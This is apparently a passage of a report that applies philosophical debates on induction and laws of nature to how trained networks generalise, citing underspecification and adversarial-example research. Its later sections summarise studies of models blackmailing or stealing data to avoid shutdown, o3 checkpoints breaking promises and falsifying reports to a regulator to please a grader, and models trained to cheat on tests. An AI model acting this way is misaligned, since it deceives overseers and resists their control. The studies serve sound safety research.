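David Armstrong held that a law is a relation of necessity, $N$, between two properties $F$ and $G$, so that anything that has $F$ must also have $G$. In *What Is a Law of Nature?* (1983), he used this idea to present induction as an inference in two steps. If every $F$ observed so far has been $G$, we first infer that $N(F, G)$ holds, because according to Armstrong this is the best explanation of what we have observed, and it is rational to believe the best explanation. We then deduce from $N(F, G)$ that all $F$s are $G$s, including those that nobody has observed.

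Armstrong thought that Humeans could not take the first step, from an observed pattern to a law that explains it. On the simplest Humean view, the law that all $F$s are $G$s is just the fact that the observed $F$s are $G$ and the unobserved ones are too. The first half is what needs explaining, and the second half is about other $F$s, so it doesn't explain why the observed ones are $G$.

Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, accepts for the sake of argument that a necessary connection would best explain a regularity that held throughout all time. But the evidence covers only the past, and the more modest hypothesis that $F$ and $G$ have been necessarily connected *so far* explains it equally well. That hypothesis does not imply that even the next $F$ will be $G$. Inferring that the connection always holds requires induction, which is what Armstrong set out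 to justify.

One could defend Armstrong by saying that a connection which could lapse would not be necessary. But Beebee points out that Armstrong regards $N$ as contingent, so the same two properties exist without it in some possible worlds. It is then hard to see why $N$ could not stop holding in this world. One could also argue that a timeless connection is simpler, because a temporary one needs an end date and any particular date would be arbitrary. But the hypothesis that the connection has held so far does not require a date. Similarly, an injury to a football team's best striker can be a good explanation of why the team has not been scoring, even if it leaves open when the striker will return. The timeless hypothesis does predict more, but a sceptic about induction doubts that anyone has grounds for believing predictions, so Armstrong cannot count this in its favour without assuming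 what the sceptic denies.

Eduardo Castro defended Armstrong by arguing that one timeless connection unifies all the time-limited ones. Psillos (2017), in *Induction and Natural Necessities*, replies that there are only two conceptions of necessity, rather than many connections to unify. Connections cannot break on the first conception, but on the second they may have a "best before" date or condition. Psillos models the second on the Curie point, the temperature above which a magnetic material stops being magnetic. A thing's nature might similarly include a condition under which its behaviour changes. In *Best Before Date Necessity*, Castro denies that breakable connections explain the evidence as well as timeless ones. Psillos also objects that, even if timeless connections explain the evidence better, inference to the best explanation goes beyond its premises, as induction does, so anyone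 who doubts induction can doubt this inference for the same reason.

Brian Ellis's version relies on dispositional essentialism and seems safer, because an electron could not stop repelling other electrons and still be an electron. Ellis concludes that people who have good reason to think that something belongs to a natural kind, and that the kind has a certain nature, have good reason to expect the same of everything of that kind. Beebee answers that people can still doubt whether the next thing belongs to the kind. Jadeite and nephrite differ chemically but look so similar that people call both jade. The white crystals in tomorrow's salt cellar might likewise be an unknown substance that resembles salt but does not dissolve. Even if every electron repels other electrons by definition, the next particle could be what Beebee calls a "schmelectron", which behaves quite differently.

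Beebee concludes that a Humean who believes nature is regular at all times has as good a reason to expect the next $F$ to be $G$ as an opponent who believes in timeless necessity, and that neither can support their belief without induction.

### Bhogal's case against the Humean

In *Induction and the Glue of the World*, Bhogal accepts that neither side can convince a sceptic. But philosophers also want a coherent theory that they themselves find attractive and on which people can learn about unobserved cases. Armstrong has one, since he can maintain that an unchanging law is the best explanation of an observed pattern. Bhogal argues that Humeans can't have one because of principles they themselves accept.

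The argument starts from the connection between induction and explanation. Suppose everyone with a certain gene in a medical study also has anaemia, but the researchers think this is a fluke because of what they know about the gene. They should not expect to find the same correlation outside the study. Galen Strawson imagined a computer screen of 800 by 400 pixels that gives each pixel a random colour ten times a second and, by luck, shows what looks like a film of a woman entering a house and putting on a kettle. Viewers who know how the screen works should expect the picture to dissolve into coloured dots rather than show the kettle boiling.

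Bhogal first considers a simple argument. People who think an observed pattern has no explanation shouldn't expect it to continue. Humeans think the regularities observed in nature have no explanation. So Humeans shouldn't expect those regularities to continue.

Bhogal rejects this argument because Humeans can deny the second premise. Loewer (1996), in *Humean Supervenience*, says that a law in the best system explains a regularity by unifying it with others. Loewer also thinks that Armstrong's complaint about self-explanation would rule out too many explanations, because on one standard view a law explains an event by logically implying it, and the fact that the law states will then always include the event. Smart (2013), in *Is the Humean defeated by induction?*, argues that brute regularities often have explanatory value, and that Armstrong is committed to accepting this.

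The improved argument asks how far an explanation reaches. Suppose that the gene and anaemia went together only because of a bias in how the researchers chose their patients. The correlation then has an explanation, but one that applies only to the sample, so it gives no reason to expect the correlation elsewhere. Or suppose that a screen plays a real film for five minutes and random colours after that. Someone who knows this and has watched for two minutes should expect three more minutes of film. Bhogal therefore argues as follows:

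- If people think that a wider pattern would have no explanation even if it held, they should not expect the observed pattern to extend that far, unless they have special information that it will.
- Humeans think that the most general regularities of the world have no explanation, whatever those regularities turn out to be.
- Humeans have no such special information.
- So Humeans should not expect observed regularities to extend to the most general regularities of the world.

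A trusted oracle's word that a fluke will continue would be special information. The second premise holds because Humeans explain a pattern by fitting it into a larger one, which they cannot do for the most general patterns. If the conservation of energy is one of these, a Humean cannot infer it from the interactions that physicists have observed. Humeans can still make smaller inductions. For example, someone who has seen 20 black ravens may expect the next five to be black, since all 25 being black could be part of the larger fact that all ravens are black. Bhogal thinks the problem is still serious, because fundamental physics depends on inferences to the most general regularities.

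Loewer had already described a scientist who is certain that Humeanism is true but gives substantial initial probability to simple, strong theories, including the true one. As evidence comes in, this scientist will probably become confident of the true theory and make successful decisions, and Loewer sees no reason to call that irrational. Bhogal would ask whether the initial probabilities are reasonable for someone who thinks that nothing explains the order in the world. *Do laws explain regularities?*, a blog post from 2016, points out that the same question arises for believers in necessary laws. There are many more ways for laws to be complicated than to be simple, so these believers also need a reason to expect simple ones.

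In an earlier article that Bhogal discusses, Beebee replies that people take themselves to know that the universe is orderly, whereas the viewers of Strawson's screen know that its colours are random. Bhogal answers that anyone who thinks the order is a run of luck should lose confidence that it will last, as someone would on learning how the screen works. But the screen has a randomising device with known chances, and Bhogal concedes that the Humean's world doesn't. Saying that the most general regularities have no explanation doesn't imply that a chance process produced them. The screen example therefore makes the first premise look more secure than it is for the universe as a whole. Bhogal, who is a Humean, hopes for an answer of this sort, one that treats the most general regularities as a special case.

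### Norton's local facts

John Norton thinks it is a mistake to search for a general justification of induction. In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference* (2022), he notes that the rule "some As are B, so all As are B" nearly always gives false conclusions unless people choose the As and Bs with care. Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride and, from that one sample, declared what its crystals look like in general. She did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or roughly at room temperature, though her sample was both. Her conclusion about the crystals was justified because earlier chemists had established, with great effort, that each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic form, a fact known as Haüy's Principle.

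Norton concludes that facts about the subject license inductions, and that no universal rule does. For example, nobody can say how the series 1, 3, 5, 7 continues without knowing where it comes from. If the numbers are those of the right-hand pages of a book, the next is 9. If they are the first decimal digits of 359/2645, it is 2. Galileo found the series in the distances that a body falls in successive equal intervals of time, and also found that the proportions stay the same whatever interval one chooses. If the interval is twice as long, the distances become 1 + 3, 5 + 7, 9 + 11 and so on, or 4, 12, 20, which are again in the proportions 1, 3, 5. Norton shows that this can hold for every choice of interval only if the total distance fallen in time $t$ is proportional to $t^p$ for some fixed $p$. The first two measurements then settle the matter:

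$$\frac{2^p - 1^p}{1^p - 0^p} = 3, \qquad \text{so } p = 2.$$

One fact about falling bodies thus does work that people might otherwise credit to simplicity or to the best explanation.

An obvious objection is that people know such facts only through other inductions, which need further facts to license them. In *The Large Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton replies that Hume's problem in its traditional form does not arise on this view, because the problem affects logics built on universal rules and here there is no such rule to justify. This will probably not satisfy a determined sceptic. For anyone who already accepts some inductions, though, Norton's view is useful in practice because it directs attention to the particular fact that a new induction needs.

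### From time to scope

None of these philosophers was writing about trained networks. The conclusions about the price model are this report's extension of their arguments.

Beebee's original worry hardly matters for a network whose weights stay fixed, but a similar worry arises if we replace "so far" with "in the tested range". Let $L$ be the limited hypothesis that the weights give correct replies to all dollar questions, and $G$ the general hypothesis that they do so for all dollar and lira questions. Like Beebee's "so far", $L$ leaves open whether the model also replies correctly in lira, and it explains correct replies on every dollar test just as well as $G$ does.

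Probability theory makes the consequence exact. Let $E$ be the result that the model answered every sampled dollar question correctly. Both hypotheses imply $E$, so by Bayes' theorem the result multiplies the probability of each by the same factor, $1/P(E)$, and

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(L \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(L)}.$$

Suppose that before the tests a developer gives $L$ a probability of 10 per cent and $G$ a probability of 5 per cent. A long run of tests without errors may raise $L$ almost to certainty, and $G$ will rise with it to almost 50 per cent. The tests therefore support $G$, but further dollar questions cannot raise its probability above 50 per cent. That limit is the probability the developer initially gave to a model being right in lira if it is right in dollars. Loewer's scientist would set it high if $G$ looked simple and strong. Whether that is reasonable depends on what networks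 are like.

The limited hypothesis is also more plausible for a network than for a law of nature. John Foster objected to time-limited laws, arguing that it would be puzzling for one moment to have such significance in the structure of the universe. It wouldn't be puzzling for a network's pattern to hold only for prices with a dollar sign if nearly all the prices in its training data were in dollars. Psillos's Curie point also has a counterpart in networks, since a model might compare amounts correctly until the software splits a price into too many fragments.

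### What training explains

The training that makes such a limit plausible also explains why the model succeeds. If an engineer asks each of a thousand untrained networks ten yes-or-no questions, and the networks answer at random, about one of them will get all ten right. Nobody who knew this would expect that network to do better than chance on an eleventh question, any more than they would expect the kettle to boil on Strawson's screen. A trained network's success is different, because training repeatedly changed its weights in whatever direction reduced its errors.

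Like the explanation for the five-minute film, this one covers only the kinds of input on which training rewarded correct replies. It gives some reason to expect correct replies to price questions in lira if the training data contained price questions in many currencies, but none if they were all in dollars. The model might still succeed in lira because it had acquired a method that ignores currency signs. That method would then explain its success, but the training history alone does not show that the model has it.

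Even someone with all the training data would have trouble saying which new situations the explanation covers, because training rewards replies to particular prompts, and each prompt belongs to many kinds at once. The classifier that relied on snow was rewarded on photographs that showed both wolves and snow. Its training history explains its success equally well whether we describe them as photographs of wolves or as photographs of snow.

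Reading the weights doesn't settle this either. An engineer can explain any single reply by listing the multiplications that produced it, and could in principle do this for every dollar question. Bhogal excludes explanations of this kind. In the anaemia study, each patient's medical history explains why that patient has the gene and the disease, but all the histories together would still leave the correlation a coincidence. To justify expecting correct replies about lira, people need a single explanation for correct replies in both currencies, for instance that the same part of the network compares the amounts whichever currency sign precedes them. Experiments on the network's internal mechanisms can test whether it does.

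Bhogal's final argument is a weak objection to a Humean who wants to know about the price model's answers in lira. It concerns the most general regularities of the world, and the model's success is not one of them. A Humean can explain that success as part of larger patterns in the network's calculations and training. The argument would be a problem only for someone who summarised the model's replies and ignored everything else, because "correct in dollars and lira" might then be the largest pattern available, with nothing larger to explain it.

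Armstrong's inference doesn't help the causal-powers account, because it fails for scope as it does for time. Ellis's version does no better. Beebee's doubt about electrons was whether the next particle belongs to the known kind, whereas here the doubt is about what the known network can do. Believers in powers can naturally ask whether one power produces the correct replies in both currencies. A Humean can ask whether the network uses the same pattern of calculation for both, and they would look for the same evidence.

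Norton's view fits the tester's situation better than either account. Norton mentions random sampling among the facts that license probabilities, and it licenses the conclusion about other dollar questions. Extending that conclusion to lira requires a different fact, either about this network's workings or about networks in general. A counterpart of Haüy's Principle might be that models of a certain design which compare amounts correctly in one currency generally do so in others. Researchers could establish that by testing many such models, and people could then rely on it whether they saw it as a mere pattern or as the work of a power. Like Haüy's Principle, it would need the word "generally", and a new way of training could make it unreliable.

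## Experiments that retrain the network or change its input

Researchers can look for the kind of general fact about networks that Norton's view calls for by training many networks in the same way and comparing their behaviour in new situations. A tester with only one network can instead change its inputs and see which changes affect its outputs.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

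Training software usually sets the starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples. Both depend on a number called the random seed, so repeating the training with another seed produces different weights. Developers rarely worry about this, because the new network usually gets almost the same score on a held-out test.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, asked whether networks that do equally well on held-out tests also behave alike on other inputs. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many such networks. They trained sets of networks that differed only in some arbitrary choice, checked that the held-out scores were nearly equal, and then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe one aspect of behaviour.

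For the main vision experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in their seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger classifier, BiT, which all started from the same weights, learned earlier from a much bigger collection, and differed only in the last stage of training. One stress test, ImageNet-C, uses the ImageNet test photographs with artificial damage such as pixelation. The other, ObjectNet, uses new photographs of familiar kinds of object in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

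| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images. That drop could have many causes, including the plain fact that a pixelated image contains less information. The spread of 2.4 points is harder to explain away, because these networks had the same design, the same training data and practically the same held-out score. Nor is it noise from the choice of test images. The ImageNet test has 50,000 photographs. If the seed merely decided, independently for each photograph, whether a network got it right, the standard deviation between networks would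 be at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.197 \times 0.803}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.0018,$$

or 0.18 points. The observed spread is thirteen times that, so some seeds produced networks that cope better with pixelation in general.

D'Amour and colleagues treat this variation as a sign of underspecification, and contrast it with a failure that the training data cause. They cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helps to predict the labels in such a collection, so a network that uses it will score better on held-out data than one that doesn't. Every network from that procedure should therefore learn to use the ink and fail in the same way on unmarked skin. With pixelation, by contrast, the correlations between the fifty networks' ordinary accuracy and their accuracy on the damaged images were weak, and none was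 clearly different from zero. Choosing the network with the best held-out score would therefore not have been a way to find the one most accurate on damaged images.

Networks with nearly equal scores can also behave differently. On ObjectNet the ResNet-50 networks all got about 26 per cent right, with a spread of 0.2 points, yet two of them picked at random gave different labels to 51 per cent of the images. On ordinary photographs from the same categories they disagreed on about 25 per cent. Since both networks were usually wrong on ObjectNet, much of their disagreement there must be between different wrong labels.

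The main medical experiment used ten networks that detect an eye disease caused by diabetes from photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random start of their last stage of training. For the stress test, D'Amour and colleagues used photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The networks varied more in how well they ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones on the new camera than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, and results from small samples vary more. In a test that allowed for this, the difference in spread was still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues also compared how well two of the networks' stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two networks were nearly identical on each of the four familiar cameras and clearly different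 on the new one. A similar experiment with ten classifiers of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied between networks by more than chance would suggest for one of the four skin types examined (p = 0.03), a result D'Amour and colleagues call exploratory.

These results matter for anyone looking for a counterpart of Haüy's Principle. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is projectible from one ResNet-50 to the next, so a developer who has tested a few can predict another's score to within a fraction of a point. For pixelated photographs, the developer can predict only that such a network will do badly, and has to test it to find out how badly. This variation between networks is awkward for both philosophical accounts, because the fifty networks have almost the same test record to summarise and the same training history to explain whatever powers they have.

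Repeated training with new seeds probably understates the range of possible networks, because nothing makes the new network differ from the old one. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, forced the difference. For any input, a network has a gradient, a list of numbers stating how much its output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. They trained several networks together and added a penalty that grows as the gradients of any two networks point along the same line:

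$$\text{penalty} = \cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\, \nabla_x f_2(x)\big).$$

The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles. A small change that most affects one network then has, to a first approximation, no effect on the other. They obtained three networks that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions about pictures but relied on different parts of each picture. They conclude that, without further assumptions, one cannot tell from a held-out score which of these networks will do best on a different mix of inputs.

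### The same question for language models

Developers usually first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. BiT went through similar stages. Its copies shared all of the early training but still differed on damaged images, so a shared first stage does not remove the problem.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a recent experiment with language models that varied the earlier stage instead. A team led by Chloe Li trained one model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie de Meaux, to pro-American values, and an otherwise identical model on documents that attributed them to affordability. The team then fine-tuned both models on the same statements of these preferences. Afterwards,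 the first model leaned towards pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products even in art and fashion. Testing the models only on cheese would have given no reason to expect this difference.

The two models were deliberately made different, so the experiment doesn't show how much changing the seed alone would matter. It does show that models of a current kind can behave differently in other fields after identical fine-tuning, because of their earlier training. Li's team used earlier training to reduce harmful behaviour. They tested scenarios where a model receives information that someone is about to shut it down, and it could prevent this by blackmail or data theft. Training first on documents that explain the model's intended values cut the average rate of harmful behaviour from 54 to 7 per cent in one model and from 68 to 5 per cent in another. The team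 had not yet tested the method under the pressure of reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program called the grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score highly more likely. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a case where two ways of doing a task get the same score. It finds that whichever way the model already favours can become more dominant during training, so a small initial difference can grow into a large difference in behaviour without affecting the score.

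*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows such changes inside a real model with a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let $z$ measure how strongly each of a population's members shows a trait and let $w$ be the number of offspring each leaves. The average of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

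The first term describes selection, in which a trait spreads if its bearers leave more offspring. The second covers changes between parent and offspring. For a language model, the population is the model's attempts at a task, and reward takes the place of offspring. The experiment trained a model on school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity at the twelfth layer. Training altered only later layers, so the feature values for any given text stayed the same, leaving only the first term. Over 20 rounds of training, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average moved, although the size and course of the change varied.

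A trait can covary positively with reward without contributing to it. Brown fur, for example, will spread in a population if the brown animals also happen to be the fast ones. Training may likewise leave a model with behaviours that merely accompanied its successes, and testing whether the model succeeds will not identify those behaviours.

### Two motives that give the same test results

A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever it expects the grader to reward behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, designed an experiment to tell the two apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here need only mean information that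 the model has absorbed and acts on.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, staff memos and textbooks, which describe a world where the grader has a certain preference. They did this instead of writing in the prompt that the grader likes one thing and the user another, because a capable model may disbelieve such a statement, or treat it as a test and produce what it takes the testers to want. The documents did not describe models acting on the grader's preference, because the model might simply have imitated them.

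Their simplest cases concern programming style. Python has two common ways to build a list, a compact one called a comprehension and a longer one called a for-loop, and often either will do. If a model reads that graders reward comprehensions and starts to write them, it may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In preliminary trials this second kind of inference spoiled the measurement. So each model learned about two parties with opposite tastes, and a second copy of the same model learned the reverse. Writing $R$ for the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

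$$R(\text{grader likes them, user doesn't}) - R(\text{user likes them, grader doesn't}).$$

The result is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the user. A general tendency to use comprehensions affects both copies and so cancels out.

They applied this to saved copies (checkpoints) of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the measure moved towards the grader as training went on, whether the opposing party was the user or OpenAI's leadership. When neither party was the grader, the measure changed comparatively little.

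The most striking result comes from tasks in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then cannot finish without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had learned the opposite. At the late checkpoint, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent. At an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The change of belief therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 late in training and by about two early on. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a second setting, where the model does badly unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

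Suppose a developer had tested the second late copy, the one that expected a reward for honesty. The generalisation "This model keeps its promises" would have been true in 91 per cent of the trials. It would have been a good basis for predicting how the copy would treat another promise of the same kind, but a very bad one for predicting what it would do if it came to expect a different grader. A believer in powers would say that two different dispositions can produce the same record of kept promises. A Humean can say that the record is too short to include the condition the behaviour depends on. On either view, it took an experiment on the weights to find that condition.

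Fine-tuning changes the network, so the copies that answered the questions were not quite the model under study. This resembles a fink, a device that changes a thing's disposition when the thing is tested. Training the early checkpoint on either set of documents also had the side effect of making broken promises much rarer, perhaps because any talk of honesty made honesty more prominent. Comparing the two copies removes the side effects they share, but not the effect of any difference in how persuasively the documents described the two parties. Højmark and colleagues matched the documents in length, number and tone, but admit they cannot rule out every such difference.

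Their best reply to this worry is a test on models with known aims. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. In another model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the same model without that training. The measure evidently responds to what it should, at least in programming, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tried. A model might use its beliefs about graders when it writes code but never in ordinary conversation.

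### Varied training

The standard way to prevent a shortcut is to train on more varied examples. A few photographs of wolves on grass would have counted against the snow rule. This may not work for reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy model, that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is very improbable at the start.

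An example with invented numbers shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model starts out 1,000 times as likely to use a trick that works for one kind of task as to work out what the grader wants. Suppose also that reinforcing a single strategy throughout training would multiply its weight by 10,000. With one kind of task, both strategies earn reward on every attempt and grow by the same factor, so the trick stays 1,000 times as likely. With ten kinds of task, each needing its own trick, each trick is reinforced for only a tenth of training and grows by a factor of only $10{,}000^{1/10} \approx 2.5$. Working out what the grader wants earns reward in all ten, so it still grows by 10,000 and ends up about four times as likely as each trick.

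The intended behaviour should also benefit from variety if it earns reward in every environment. Variety works against rules that depend on something peculiar to one environment, but it can't work against a rule that depends on something all the environments share, such as having a grader. Whether real training follows this pattern is an open question. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test such arguments quantitatively. The o3 results show that reward-seeking rises with *more* training, but not whether it rises with more varied training when the amount of computing is fixed. A direct test would train two copies of a model with equal computing, one on a narrow set of tasks and one on a wide set, and compare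 them using Højmark and colleagues' method.

### Changing the input and keeping the network

Altering inputs takes less work than retraining, because the tester can leave the weights alone. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish tests that compare groups within the existing data, tests that use a new mix of inputs, and contrastive tests, which alter individual inputs and compare the model's replies to both versions. Contrastive tests come closest to a counterfactual. A tester might reword an examination question, change its numbers or add an irrelevant sentence. Each alteration tests a different claim about what the model's success depends on.

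It pays to record such results pair by pair. Imagine a model that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right as originally written and 880 right after rewording. It may have lost 20 questions and gained none, or it may have lost 120 and gained 100. The average falls by two points in both cases. In the second, though, the rewording changed the outcome of 220 questions, so the wording matters a great deal to this model even if the average hardly shows it. (This assumes that the tester has removed the randomness of sampling, which could produce some changes of its own.)

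Altering a question may also change more than the tester intended. Longer numbers make a calculation harder for anyone, so a lower score after the numbers are changed does not prove that the model had memorised the original answers. A reader might reasonably take an added sentence as a hint, even if it looks irrelevant to the tester. Comparing the model with people on the same altered questions helps with both problems.

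Stray details in a prompt can affect current language models in ways that a reader of the question would not expect. A late checkpoint of o3 answered 4 when it was asked for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a block of data, apparently left there by accident, that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

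Some failures shrink as networks improve. On images with altered contrast, ResNet-50 was 9 per cent accurate and BiT was 46 per cent accurate. On pixelated images, their accuracies were 20 and 56 per cent. BiT is larger and was trained on far more photographs, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped. BiT still made errors, and for altered contrast the spread between its copies was more than twice as large as for ResNet-50. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that as networks grow, what the training leaves open may account for a larger part of the remaining errors.

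A failure on an altered input shows conclusively that the generalisation does not hold for that network and that input. A series of failures also shows along which dimension it breaks. Success along one dimension is much weaker evidence that the generalisation holds along others. ResNet-50 lost about 15 points when brightness was altered and 67 when contrast was altered, although both are simple properties of the light in a photograph and many people would expect a classifier that copes with one to cope with the other. Testing brightness alone would not have revealed the larger drop.

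Failures that depend on combinations of features are harder to find. With 20 features that are either present or absent, changing one at a time takes 21 tests for each question. Finding a failure that appears only when two particular features occur together requires a test that includes both, and there are 190 possible pairs. There are over a million combinations in total. A tester can sample them at random to bound the average failure rate across them, but the bound covers only the 20 features that somebody thought to include.

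### What makes two inputs close

Testers usually choose altered inputs that seem close to the originals, normally meaning that a person would hardly notice the difference or would consider it unimportant. Adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool classifiers, show that this standard can badly mislead testers about how a network will respond.

A simple calculation explains how an invisible change can have a large effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of these numbers, that every weight has the same size $m$, and that each number may change by at most a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by about

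$$\varepsilon m \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\, \varepsilon m.$$

If instead every change has the sign that raises the score, the changes add up and the score moves by $150{,}528\,\varepsilon m$, 388 times as much. Real networks often behave approximately like a simple sum for small changes, and anyone with the weights can compute the right signs from the gradient. Random testing misses these adversarial images because random signs almost never line up this way. A classifier could tolerate nearly all small disturbances and still have an adversarial image very close to almost every photograph in the test.

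Teney and colleagues call such inputs an extreme case of unfamiliar ones. In their view, natural photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, and changing isolated pixels moves an image off that sheet. They therefore penalised their networks for being sensitive to changes that lead off it. If they are right, the altered panda only looks like a nearby situation.

Buckner takes a different view of what may be happening, based on an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training photographs slightly so that an existing network gave them chosen wrong labels, then trained new networks on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. To a person, the new training set would look mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new networks did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. So the invisible alterations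 must have contained something that is actually correlated with being a cat.

Buckner does not conclude that networks have found deep properties of cats. A pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact, produced by the way an instrument or method works. A lens flare, the streak of light that a camera adds when it points near the sun, reliably indicates where the sun is, but it isn't part of the landscape. Buckner also gives the mathematical example of the Gibbs phenomenon. When a signal with a sudden jump is represented as a sum of smooth waves, the sum overshoots next to the jump by about 9 per cent of the jump's height, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but not lower. The overshoot reliably indicates a jump, even though the original signal has no overshoot. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of such artefacts for deep learning before they can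 say which of a network's strange features are real.

A tester can use this distinction to judge how far a pattern should extend. A feature of the animals should still appear in photographs from another camera, but a pattern that comes from the lens or from how the network processes images lasts only while that lens or processing stays the same. Two networks may use features of both kinds and get the same held-out score, because the held-out photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. This could explain why the retina classifiers diverged on an unfamiliar camera, though the experiment did not establish it.

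Human similarity is therefore a poor measure of what is close for a network, although it often indicates whether the *correct* answer should stay the same. Distance in the input can be calculated exactly, by adding up the differences between pixels or counting the letters that differ between two prompts, but it can mislead. If a picture of a fine chessboard pattern moves sideways by one square, every pixel changes from black to white or back, but a person sees the same pattern. In text, inserting the word "not" takes a few keystrokes and can reverse the right answer, whereas a translation into French changes nearly every word and leaves the answer the same. Measuring along the sheet of natural inputs, as Teney and colleagues propose, avoids some of these problems, but finding the sheet requires a broad sample of the inputs expected in use, which testers often lack.

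Distance inside the network seems more promising. Each input produces a list of neuron outputs at every layer, and one can measure the distance between the lists for two inputs. This distance depends on the layer, since early layers still resemble the input and late ones resemble the reply. How much a difference matters also depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next step ignores the first and multiplies the second by 100. Two inputs that differ only by 5 in the first neuron are far apart by the usual measure but get the same result, while two that differ only by 0.1 in the second are close together but get results that differ by 10. Identifying the differences that matter therefore requires some knowledge of how the network works.

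Measuring the internal distance to a new prompt requires running the network on it, and then the reply is available too. The measure is therefore of little use for predicting replies, but when the network is in use and the correct reply isn't known, it can still serve as a warning that the network's reply may be wrong.

How far the effects of training spread gives another measure. If a small training step raises a network's output for an input $x$, its output for another input $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to

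$$\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and each gradient lists how the output would respond to a small change in each weight. Two inputs are close in this sense if training on one alters the reply to the other. The results can be startling. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also advised bored users to try expired medicines. Training another model to use nineteenth-century names for birds led it to give nineteenth-century opinions about women. Few people would have called these situations nearby.

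In a later experiment the effects spread much less widely. Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's model Claude in environments that encouraged cheating. As Astral Codex Ten reports, it cheated on other graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model when nothing suggested a grade. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to help with such requests when they told it that its answer would be graded and made a grader clearly visible. In these tests, then, whether the model misbehaved depended more on signs of grading than on what it was asked to do.

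A tester can also treat disagreement between retrained copies as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, without choosing a layer or a way to compare prompts. Pairs of BiT networks gave different labels to 6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and to 25 per cent of the less familiar photographs in ObjectNet. D'Amour and colleagues note that other researchers already use groups of networks to detect such inputs. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is safe. If all the copies of a skin classifier had learned to rely on the surgeons' ink, they might all call an unmarked cancer harmless.

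## Predicting changed cases from internal mechanisms and from behaviour

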